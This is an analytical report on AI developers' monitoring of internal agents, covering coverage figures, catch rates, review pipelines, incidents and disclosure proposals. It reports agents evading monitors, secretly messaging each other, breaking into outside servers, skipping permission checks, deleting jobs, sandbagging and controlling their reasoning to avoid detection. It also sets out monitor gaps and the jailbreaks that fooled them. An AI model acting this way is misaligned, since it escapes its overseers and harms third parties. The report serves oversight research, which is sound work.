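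Some agents encoded commands to get them past monitors, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. That judgement depends on the agent's intent, which people can disagree about. In one run, an agent that was asked "What is the time" hundreds of times began to answer with text that looked like a user's instructions, including a command to delete security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while one reader of its post thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

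| Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 99.9% coverage | Traffic from internal coding agents |
| Tens of millions of runs | Internal coding runs monitored over five months |
| About 1,000 moderate alerts | Runs flagged at that level, many of them deliberate tests |
| No alerts at the highest level | Real runs only |
| 30 minutes | Time within which higher-severity cases go to human review |

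If the monitor read at least 10 million runs, 1,000 alerts amount to at most one per 10,000 runs. Either the agents rarely did anything this serious or the monitor rarely detected it. Some of the alerts came from tests rather than real work, but readers can't tell how many because the total combines the two. To estimate precision, they would also need to know how many alerts the reviewers upheld.

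Milder misbehaviour was more common, but *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives only an upper limit on how often it occurred. Each common type made up less than 1% of traffic, or fewer than 100,000 in 10 million runs.

The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom-built set-ups and agents running on employees' own machines, so it isn't a random sample of coding work. An unusual set-up may also give an agent unusual access. The 30 minutes is the time until a case goes to a reviewer, and doesn't include the time the reviewer takes to decide or to stop the agent.

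### Employee reports as a benchmark

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, and had found further incidents that employees had not reported. This 100% rate covers only the reported cases, and it matches the monitor's overall recall only if those cases are no easier to catch than the rest.

Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 runs, obviously in 100 of them and subtly in 900. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 100 obvious cases and 90 of the subtle ones. It has flagged every case employees reported, but its recall is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

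The number of reports also matters, because a monitor that catches only 90% of the cases employees notice would still catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. The additional incidents count in the monitor's favour, but they also show that employees miss incidents, which makes their reports a weak benchmark. The claim is still worth publishing, because a monitor that missed cases its own users had noticed would have a serious flaw.

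One reader asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. A researcher who worked on the system replied that an agent would first have to come up with such an attack. The researcher said the monitor would probably detect this planning, because the models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor and hard for the models to control. Testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was now a high priority, the researcher added.

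Another reader worried that GPT-5.4 might not report other copies of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read every run. The researcher still thought the most powerful models made the best main monitors, partly because most of the misalignment OpenAI saw came from agents fixated on completing their tasks. This was a fair defence of the design, but neither answer included a recall figure. The first answer also relied on the assumption that models could not control their reasoning, which OpenAI's own tests contradicted six months later.

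### The evaluations the monitors did not read

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that credited the company with extensive monitoring of internal deployments. The same day, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations gained administrator access to an internal server.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, requires agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared server called Artifactory. They found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

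Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model powered most of these agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's coding monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's technical report, also published on 26 August, explains that its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. The March figure could therefore have been accurate and still given readers no information about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

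A developer has to report monitoring coverage separately for each type of use, because a company-wide percentage can be high even when one type isn't monitored at all. For example, if a monitor reads 99.9% of 10 million coding runs and none of 50,000 evaluation runs, it still covers 99.4% of all runs.

In August OpenAI described its earlier coverage as a "significant majority" of internal coding agent usage. That is consistent with 99.9%, but few people would describe 99.9% that way. The two statements may be based on different totals, or coverage may have fallen after March.

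Better coverage alone might not have prevented the attack, because people had already seen several warning signs:

- In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
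- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken control of it at administrator level. They rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the message board.

OpenAI discovered the full extent of the activity only after another security alert on 19 July, eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the blog post of the same day says they should have done so.

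In a monitoring report, the 27 June decision would count as a miss at human review. The alert would still be counted as a success in both the number of flags and the number of flags reviewed.

OpenAI says that its late-August monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking systems outside their task. But OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on future incidents.

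"More than a day" may also have been too late for another victim, because agents ran code in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, about 44 hours before the first breach of Hugging Face. A page to the security team also helps only if someone then stops the run.

### Gaps in the transcripts

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

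The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. The agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the virtual computers had restarted, and some ended too early. Overall, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

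So records were missing for slightly less than 10% of one week's activity on one message board. This isn't an estimate for all of OpenAI's agents. If the figure rests only on the 100 messages, sampling error alone means the share present could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. The percentage also doesn't reflect that some of the existing records were unreliable.

A monitor that works from transcripts can't read what they leave out, so missing records reduce its coverage. If transcripts contain 90% of what agents do and a monitor reads 99.9% of the transcripts, it covers about 90% of the activity. The coding agents' transcripts may well be more complete than those from the evaluations, but developers who report a coverage figure should say whether anyone has checked this.

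METR's check worked because the message board was a second record of the same actions, as the EU database is for platforms' reports. A developer could routinely match a sample of its server log entries to the transcripts.

The investigators had to rely on OpenAI for the data and could not run the research model themselves. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and had taken part in the attack. It once overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

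OpenAI and METR had also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of safeguards, so the investigation provides no evidence for or against the claim that the newer monitor would have caught the attack. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to check continuously whether monitors cover the activity that matters.

### The new monitoring rules

After the incident, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of the more powerful Astra class, it requires this monitoring in every workload with tools.

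This closes the gap between coding and research for the strongest models. The requirement still doesn't cover weaker models, although the technical report lists covering all workloads with tools as a goal. To judge compliance, readers would need to know how many runs the rule applies to and how many of those a monitor read.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, a severe case could run for up to an hour between detection and a pause. The company is working on software to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

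The most important change is that the default is now to pause. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running. OpenAI could show whether the rule works by publishing the number of severe alerts, how many led to a pause, and how long each pause took.

### The September figures

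OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released that September, gives more information than the March post about what the monitors miss, but less about what they found in live use, because its counts of flags on coding work come from a simulation.

The card describes a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says that only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered level 4.

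In March, OpenAI had said that no real run triggered the highest level (level 4). The false positives may have come later, or the March figure may have left out alerts that reviewers had dismissed. A report should give the number of alerts both before and after review. If OpenAI's statement also covers its retrospective tests on the Hugging Face attack, then the monitor rated a coordinated break-in by hundreds of agents at level 3 or below. In that case, the absence of level 4 alerts would be less reassuring.

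For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the final turn of every task. Another model imitated the tools. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) as level 3 or above.

Sol's rate is at least 13 times the rate of moderate alerts in March. That is a large increase if "moderate" then meant roughly what level 3 means now, but several other things changed. The monitor now tracks 11 categories of misalignment instead of six, and the simulation counts single turns instead of whole runs. The agents were also different, and OpenAI reported in an earlier system card that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

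Comparing Sol with Astra is fairer because both did the same tasks under the same monitor, but Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaved better or because it revealed less. In June, METR had warned that it might become *more* concerned if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. It added that outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

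The card contains evidence for both explanations. In separate tests in simulated workplace applications, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol, so its behaviour probably did improve. But Astra is also much better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The researcher's reassurance in March was reasonable for the models of that time, but it no longer holds.

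OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and measured how often monitors caught it. The table shows some of the results for monitors that were given the whole transcript except the instructions to misbehave.

| What Astra did | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy server | Monitor for this test | Caught 100% |
| Hid sabotage in a coding task | Specialised monitor | Almost no successful evasion |
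| Did coding tasks badly on purpose | First stage of the live system | Caught under 50% |
| Did the same when told to evade detection | First stage of the live system | Caught 2.1% |
| Answered questions wrongly on purpose | First stage of the live system | Caught close to 0% |

These are the recall figures that the March post lacked, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them even though they are poor. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. Employees would struggle to notice it too, since deliberately bad code can look like an honest failure. A monitor could therefore flag every case that employees report and still miss nearly all covert underperformance.

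The results apply to agents that testers told to misbehave, and OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra misbehaves at these rates unprompted. The results also show that a single recall figure for "misalignment" would be misleading, because recall depends heavily on the kind of harm and on which monitor reads the run.

Even a flagged run may not get an urgent response, because OpenAI's live system assigns each case a priority and pages the security team only for the top one. In the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority rating. OpenAI counts this as a form of evasion, which is right for an agent that can do serious damage before anyone reads a less urgent alert.

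## Anthropic's reports on monitoring its internal agents

Anthropic publishes most of its monitoring figures in Risk Reports, which it plans to issue every three to six months. These reports assess the risk of catastrophic harm from all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February 2026, and the second, which is 186 pages long, followed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises the second report's monitoring figures for security professionals.

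Both reports describe offline monitors, then automated filters, then a small amount of human reading. They measure coverage in different units, so readers can't directly compare their percentages.

### One action in ten

In February the monitor covered Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic's staff used most often to let models act directly. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.5, while the main model in internal use was the newer Opus 4.6. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands.

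The 90% is a share of employees and the 10% is a share of those employees' actions, so neither is the share of all agent activity that the monitor read. The other employees had opted out, for example because they used Claude Code on user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. If the employees who opted out used the agent as much as their colleagues did, the monitor ran on at least 9% of all actions. If they produced half of all actions, the minimum falls to 5%.

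Anthropic notes that the true coverage was higher because the monitor also read earlier actions in the same run. But if the harmful command was the last one in a run, the monitor had only a 10% chance of seeing it. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says the same monitoring covered "a large majority" of internal Claude Code use. These statements can all be true, but only the 10% figure gives a lower limit on the chance that the monitor saw a single dangerous command.

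Employees also ran agents outside Claude Code. Some of these agents had monitors, but Anthropic had not designed or tested the monitors for the kinds of sabotage the report assesses.

The Claude Code monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A classifier based on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms, and another Sonnet 4.5 tool summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. There may have been far fewer than 10,000 suspicious runs, because a monitor that rereads a run each time it samples a new command can flag the same behaviour repeatedly.

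### The sampling rates in August

By August Anthropic had two monitors for internal traffic. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, read only the model's latest output. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also read the conversation that led up to it.

The first three columns of the table follow ai.rud.is. The last two estimate the chance that the monitor reads a particular harmful step if the run has 10 or 100 exchanges of that kind left, counting the harmful one. A monitor that reads whole conversations can also find the step by sampling a later exchange, so with a sampling rate *s* and *k* exchanges left, the chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A monitor that reads only the latest output has to sample the step itself, so the chance is *s*. "Extended thinking" is reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

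| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | 10 exchanges left | 100 exchanges left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, common agent set-ups | Latest output | All | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Latest output | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls, common coding agents | Whole conversation | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Whole conversation | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
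| All other traffic | Whole conversation | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

The estimates assume that samples are independent and that the harmful step is still in the conversation when the monitor reads it. The second assumption would fail if an agent shortened its history during a long run. The estimates also do not measure whether the monitor would recognise the step as harmful.

Coverage looks good for common coding agents. It is thin elsewhere, and the fuller monitor would very probably not review a short run in which an agent does one harmful thing.

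The fuller monitor samples only 25% of the impactful tool calls, but it receives about half of the tokens that agents in the common set-ups process, because each sampled call includes the earlier text. If a run has four impactful calls spread evenly through it, the monitor would read 49% of the text on average, and with ten calls it would read 72%.

Listing rates by type of traffic is an improvement on a single figure like OpenAI's 99.9%, which did not show that OpenAI's evaluations were unmonitored. Readers still need to know how much traffic each row contains to calculate the overall share.

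After the filters, about 50 runs a week reached manual review, up from about 20 in February. If internal agent use grew by more than two and a half times over that period, people were reading a smaller share of the runs. The change from 10% to 25% is also a poor measure of progress, because the February figure was a minimum for code edits and commands by most employees, while the August figure applies to tool calls that Anthropic considers impactful.

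The figures also went out of date quickly. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and on 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had since extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use by its frontier models. A report should therefore give the date of any sampling rate it includes, and preferably the dates on which the rate changed.

### How Anthropic tested the monitor

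The February report gives the monitor's catch rate on four sets of test transcripts.

| Test transcripts | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks, with tool results written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Other attacks, from researchers linked to Apollo Research | 46 | 98% |
| Real runs that staff edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

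The edited real runs probably resemble actual work most closely, since staff picked runs that offered good opportunities for harm, but there were only five. A monitor that misses 20% of attacks would still catch all five about a third of the time. The largest set gives a more precise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%, but that interval accounts only for chance variation among attacks of the same kind.

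The age of the attacks is a bigger problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much weaker than the Opus 4.6 agents that the monitor was watching, and a more capable agent could presumably hide an attack better. Anthropic has some evidence against this concern. When it tried to get Opus 4.5 to scheme, the model was bad at doing so subtly, and Anthropic did not regard Opus 4.6 as a dramatic change from Opus 4.5. Anthropic has to make this argument again for each new generation of models.

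The staff who edited the five real runs also did not revise them in response to what the monitor caught. Such revision helped cheats evade a different Anthropic monitor, which looks for cheating during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, that monitor reliably detected about 90% of known cheats. Anthropic then let a model see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite the cheats over several rounds, after which about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because its models don't get such feedback from the monitor. However, an agent does get a little feedback if it sees which of its actions are blocked.

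In April, Anthropic reported catch rates above 80% in its risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower than the February results, but a harder set of attacks would also lower the rates, so the monitor may not have gotten worse. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the update to say that it had red-teamed (tried to defeat, in order to find weaknesses) one key component of the monitoring system and not the full system, and to clarify which datasets it had used. A dated changelog at the front of the document lists both changes, which is good practice. Without the correction, a reader could easily have taken a result for one component as a result for the whole system.

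### The stages after the first flag

The catch rates have the same limitation. In February, Anthropic tested the monitor but not the classifier that removed false alarms from the monitor's flags. According to Charnock and colleagues, by August Anthropic still had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and it sometimes updated the filters without checking how this affected the catch rate.

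If the filters removed 95% of flagged runs, as one filter did in April, February's 10,000 flags would shrink to 500 a week. Researchers read 50 of these in full. If the filters discard no harmful runs and the summaries always identify them, researchers will read nearly every harmful run that the monitor flagged. If the summaries are no better than chance, researchers will read one in ten of those harmful runs. Depending on how well the untested stages work, a first-stage catch rate of 91% could therefore mean that people read anywhere from 9% to 91% of the harmful runs in monitored traffic, and they still have to judge those runs correctly.

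In its February report, Anthropic acknowledges that it had also not evaluated how well follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model after someone notices strange behaviour. It expected these investigations to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones that lack conclusive evidence.

Anthropic has other ways to catch sabotage besides this pipeline. People review code before it enters the shared codebase, and another Claude model checks proposed changes for security flaws and for differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. These reviews might catch a backdoor that the offline monitor misses. They cover most of the important infrastructure code but only some research code, so they are less help against an agent that quietly spoils an experiment. They also need measured catch rates. Without those, a report can list the reviews as additional safeguards, but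 readers can't tell how much they reduce the risk.

### Agents that no monitor read

Charnock and colleagues report that in an assessment early in 2026, METR found that some agent traffic escaped Anthropic's monitoring and that the monitors could be deceived.

A later incident was an ordinary accident. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors did not cover that use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that ran without the usual permission checks. One of these agents deleted many other jobs on the cluster, which is how people discovered the problem.

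Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record to check. Anthropic says newer blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Someone like this would count as one unmonitored person in a figure like February's "more than 90% of employees", the same as a colleague who uses an agent to tidy spreadsheets. A better report would also break down coverage by what agents can access, for example with separate figures for runs with and without access to sensitive clusters.

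The coverage table also lacks a row for tests run by outside partners. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. That seems inconsistent with the table, which applies the 0.2% rate to internal traffic, because AISI ran these tests itself. Anthropic's monitors may not have read any of them. Partner tests deserve their own row even if the entry is zero, because partners often work with the most capable models and with some safeguards switched off.

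### Approving actions before they run

Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command that isn't on the user's approved list. This is a blocking check with a person as the monitor. In February Anthropic judged it weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Nearly every command people see is harmless, so they stop looking carefully. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

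Anthropic now uses either sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or "auto-mode" classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents. An auto-mode classifier decides whether the agent can take an action without asking the user. It can make two kinds of error, approving a harmful action or blocking a harmless one. A report needs the rates of both, with false approvals given as a share of harmful actions, not of all approvals.

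The fair comparison is between the classifier and the person it replaces, but ordinary usage figures are little help in making it. If users approve almost every request, the agent may be behaving well or the users may be clicking without reading. Similarly, users may interrupt an agent less often because they have less reason to or because they have stopped watching. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands and count how many users approve them, then test the classifier on the same commands.

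### The filter that kept no record

The longest failure in the August report involved a misuse filter, not an agent monitor. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run classifiers on its more capable models to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

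The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged left no record and never reached a reviewer. Anyone who checked the log for flagged exchanges from contractors would have found none and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well.

In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic's Risk Report listed real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from those classifiers among its protections against biological weapons. The contractors were exempt in practice, and outside vendors had vetted them. The Next Web quotes Anthropic admitting that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew this in February. The report described how the safeguards were supposed to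 work, and the company had no measurement that would have shown they were working differently.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it ran a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 5 over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argues that useful help with a biological weapon would take sustained work over weeks, which would leave more traces than a single exchange. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how much the new classifier misses. Quoting the result as 62 in 133 million would be wrong, because the 62 are transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges.

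The same fault in an agent monitor would distort the coverage figure as well as the number of flags. If a setting exempted 50,000 of 1,000,000 runs from both monitoring and logging, and monitors read the rest, the developer would report 100% coverage when the true figure was 95%. The developer would need a separate count of runs to detect the error.

A developer can also test the recording directly by regularly sending a synthetic attack through the live system and checking that a flag appears in the log. The test has to cover every route that real traffic takes. A test through Anthropic's main service would have produced a normal flag throughout those eleven months, because the fault affected only the contractors' platforms. A monitor report could give the date of the last successful test for each route and list any period when a monitor or its log was off.

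### Incidents found months later

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests took place in an outside company's environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

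Anthropic's monitors did not alert it to the three incidents. It began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the transcript review started on 23 July. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before that date, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. The office had asked the first question before and says Anthropic did not answer it. These are the right questions, because network logs provide a record that doesn't depend on the transcripts.

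The delay weakens Anthropic's February argument that, even where it didn't monitor directly, it would expect to hear about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents from the people affected. When its models entered the systems of three organisations, Anthropic found out through its own search. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the same point against the August report's argument that a seriously misbehaving model would get caught at some point. The delay is more worrying if, as Anthropic could argue, these models were pursuing a test task rather than a hidden plan, because a model with a hidden plan would have more reason to avoid notice.

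Anthropic then searched further back through 481 million transcripts and, in August, found an incident from January, before the February report came out. This raised the longest known delay in discovering an incident from about three months to about seven.

Searches on this scale can find incidents that the live monitors missed, but they have to be narrow. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a search of 481 million transcripts would wrongly flag about 48,000, which would take more than 18 years to read at 50 a week. A developer therefore has to look for something specific, such as signs that a model had reached the internet, and learns little about other kinds of harm. Because a narrow search can miss incidents, the one additional incident found is a minimum, and dividing it by 481 million doesn't give the base rate.

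A developer can also search transcripts only if they still exist. A developer that deleted them after 90 days could not have found a January incident in August. A monitor report should therefore state the retention period, along with the total number of transcripts from which any search was drawn.

Detection delays need careful reporting because early reports miss the incidents that take longest to detect. Suppose a developer has one incident at the start of each month, and finds half of them within a week and the other half after nine months. An honest report at the end of the first six months would include only the quick half, because the developer wouldn't know about the others yet. It would give an average delay of less than a week, when the true average is more than four months.

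Later reports should therefore update the figures for earlier periods as new incidents come to light. They should also give the date of each incident, the date someone recognised it, and how it was found, which may be the most informative of the three. Damage on a cluster revealed one of the incidents in this section, a competitor's announcement led to the discovery of three, and a search through old transcripts found another. Cases that a monitor catches early are less likely to become public incidents, so this list understates how often monitors catch problems. A table of all incidents, including minor ones, grouped by how they were found would correct for that.

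How an incident is graded can also delay its discovery. In one cybersecurity incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried hard to upload a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and judged the model's actions to be consistent with knowing this. When staff edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions. A monitor or reviewer who accepted the written reasoning could have classified the run as a harmless exercise. It would be safer to grade what the agent did and what it could reach, and to record the judgement about its intentions separately.

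## Proposals and laws on what AI developers should disclose about monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what to publish about their monitors. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders could not tell from the two companies' figures how well either company's system works as a whole. Its 2026 report, by Jørgensen and Homewood, makes five recommendations, and the table pairs each with a gap in what the companies have published.

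| Recommendation | Gap it would fill |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | OpenAI's 99.9% covered only coding agents, and Anthropic gave sampling rates without the volume of each type of traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Anthropic's catch rates stop at the first flag |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Neither company has published a test of its reviewers |
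| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI gave a target, and most known delays come from incidents |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Some of Anthropic's attacks came from much weaker models, and OpenAI relied on cases that employees had noticed |

The second recommendation probably matters most. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that about one in 2,000 of these reaches a human reviewer. There is no published figure for how often the filters discard a transcript containing an attack before a reviewer sees it.

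Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough end-to-end catch rate for one type of deployment, but the developer has to say where the synthetic attacks enter the pipeline. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of some traffic, and 80% of the attacks it reads go on to human review. If testers send the attacks straight to the monitor, the second figure is 80%, and multiplying it by coverage correctly gives 20%. If they hide the attacks in ordinary traffic, the second figure already includes the effect of coverage and is 20%, so multiplying by coverage again would wrongly give 5%.

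Reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, so testers could slip attacks into the normal queue. Five attacks a week would make 65 in a quarter. If reviewers escalated about 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 80% to 95%, which is precise enough to be useful.

GovAI's list leaves out false alarms. A developer could raise the second figure by sending every flagged run to human review, but at 100,000 flagged runs a week, most would go unread. The developer should therefore also publish how many runs its reviewers read in a normal week, and conduct the test at that volume.

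The delay figure can mislead too, since only detected attacks have a delay. If a monitor catches 10 of 100 attacks within five minutes and misses the other 90, the average delay is under five minutes. Reporting the share of all attacks that reviewers escalate within an hour, a day and a week would account for the missed attacks.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer had followed the fifth recommendation, because they would need to see the attacks, which developers have especially strong reasons to keep private.

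### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers host embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would work inside the company with the same access as its risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. If the company refused a request for further access, it would have to tell the evaluators why.

To check coverage, they would send agent traffic through the live pipeline and see whether a monitor reads it. They would also read the rules that assign traffic to strong or weak monitors and look for gaps in important areas, such as evaluation runs and agents with access to model weights. To check accuracy, they would try to fool the live monitors, verify the catch rates the company reports, and read a sample of flagged runs to see how many were false alarms. To check escalation and review, they would count the flags that filters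 discard and follow past cases through the queue to see whether anyone reviewed them in time.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. The monitors were missing all calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. Changing a single setting also made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so a monitor was much less likely to read it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Basic jailbreaks (text written to talk a model out of its instructions) reliably fooled the monitors, even those warned about the attack.

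A coverage percentage calculated from the monitoring system's own records could easily have missed both gaps, because the system didn't identify the traffic as something to read. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within 24 hours of METR finding it. METR's findings are good evidence that outsiders with access can find problems a published report would not show. But METR's account doesn't mention escalation or human review, so the stages that developers have tested least may not have been tested here either.

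The work is slow and expensive. The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days to six, and its AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage. Results also go out of date as developers change their monitors and give agents new tools. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be continuously present at developers, much as the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff they assess, so the proposal suggests that colleagues from outside the company periodically review their findings. Few organisations are qualified, and a permanent team at every developer would take up much of their capacity.

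### Who controls redaction

Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The report would cover the scope of the work, the findings and their evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations that the developer has not yet acted on. The developer would read the report before publication and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make the developer look bad. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with reasons for any recommendation it declines.

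Control would therefore be split, and the boundary could be hard to draw. According to Charnock and colleagues, the terms proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, let a company redact commercially sensitive information. A company could argue that a very low catch rate is commercially sensitive as well as unfavourable. The evaluator's main protection in such a dispute is the right to tell readers that something important is missing.

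Evaluators have not always had that right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information about how they use and monitor AI internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older, stricter terms. METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under newer terms. The table compares the terms for these three reports and the OpenAI investigation.

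| Assessment | What the company could do to the public account |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw without any announcement, but not veto the report |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| METR's review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Veto or redact the review (Anthropic did neither) |
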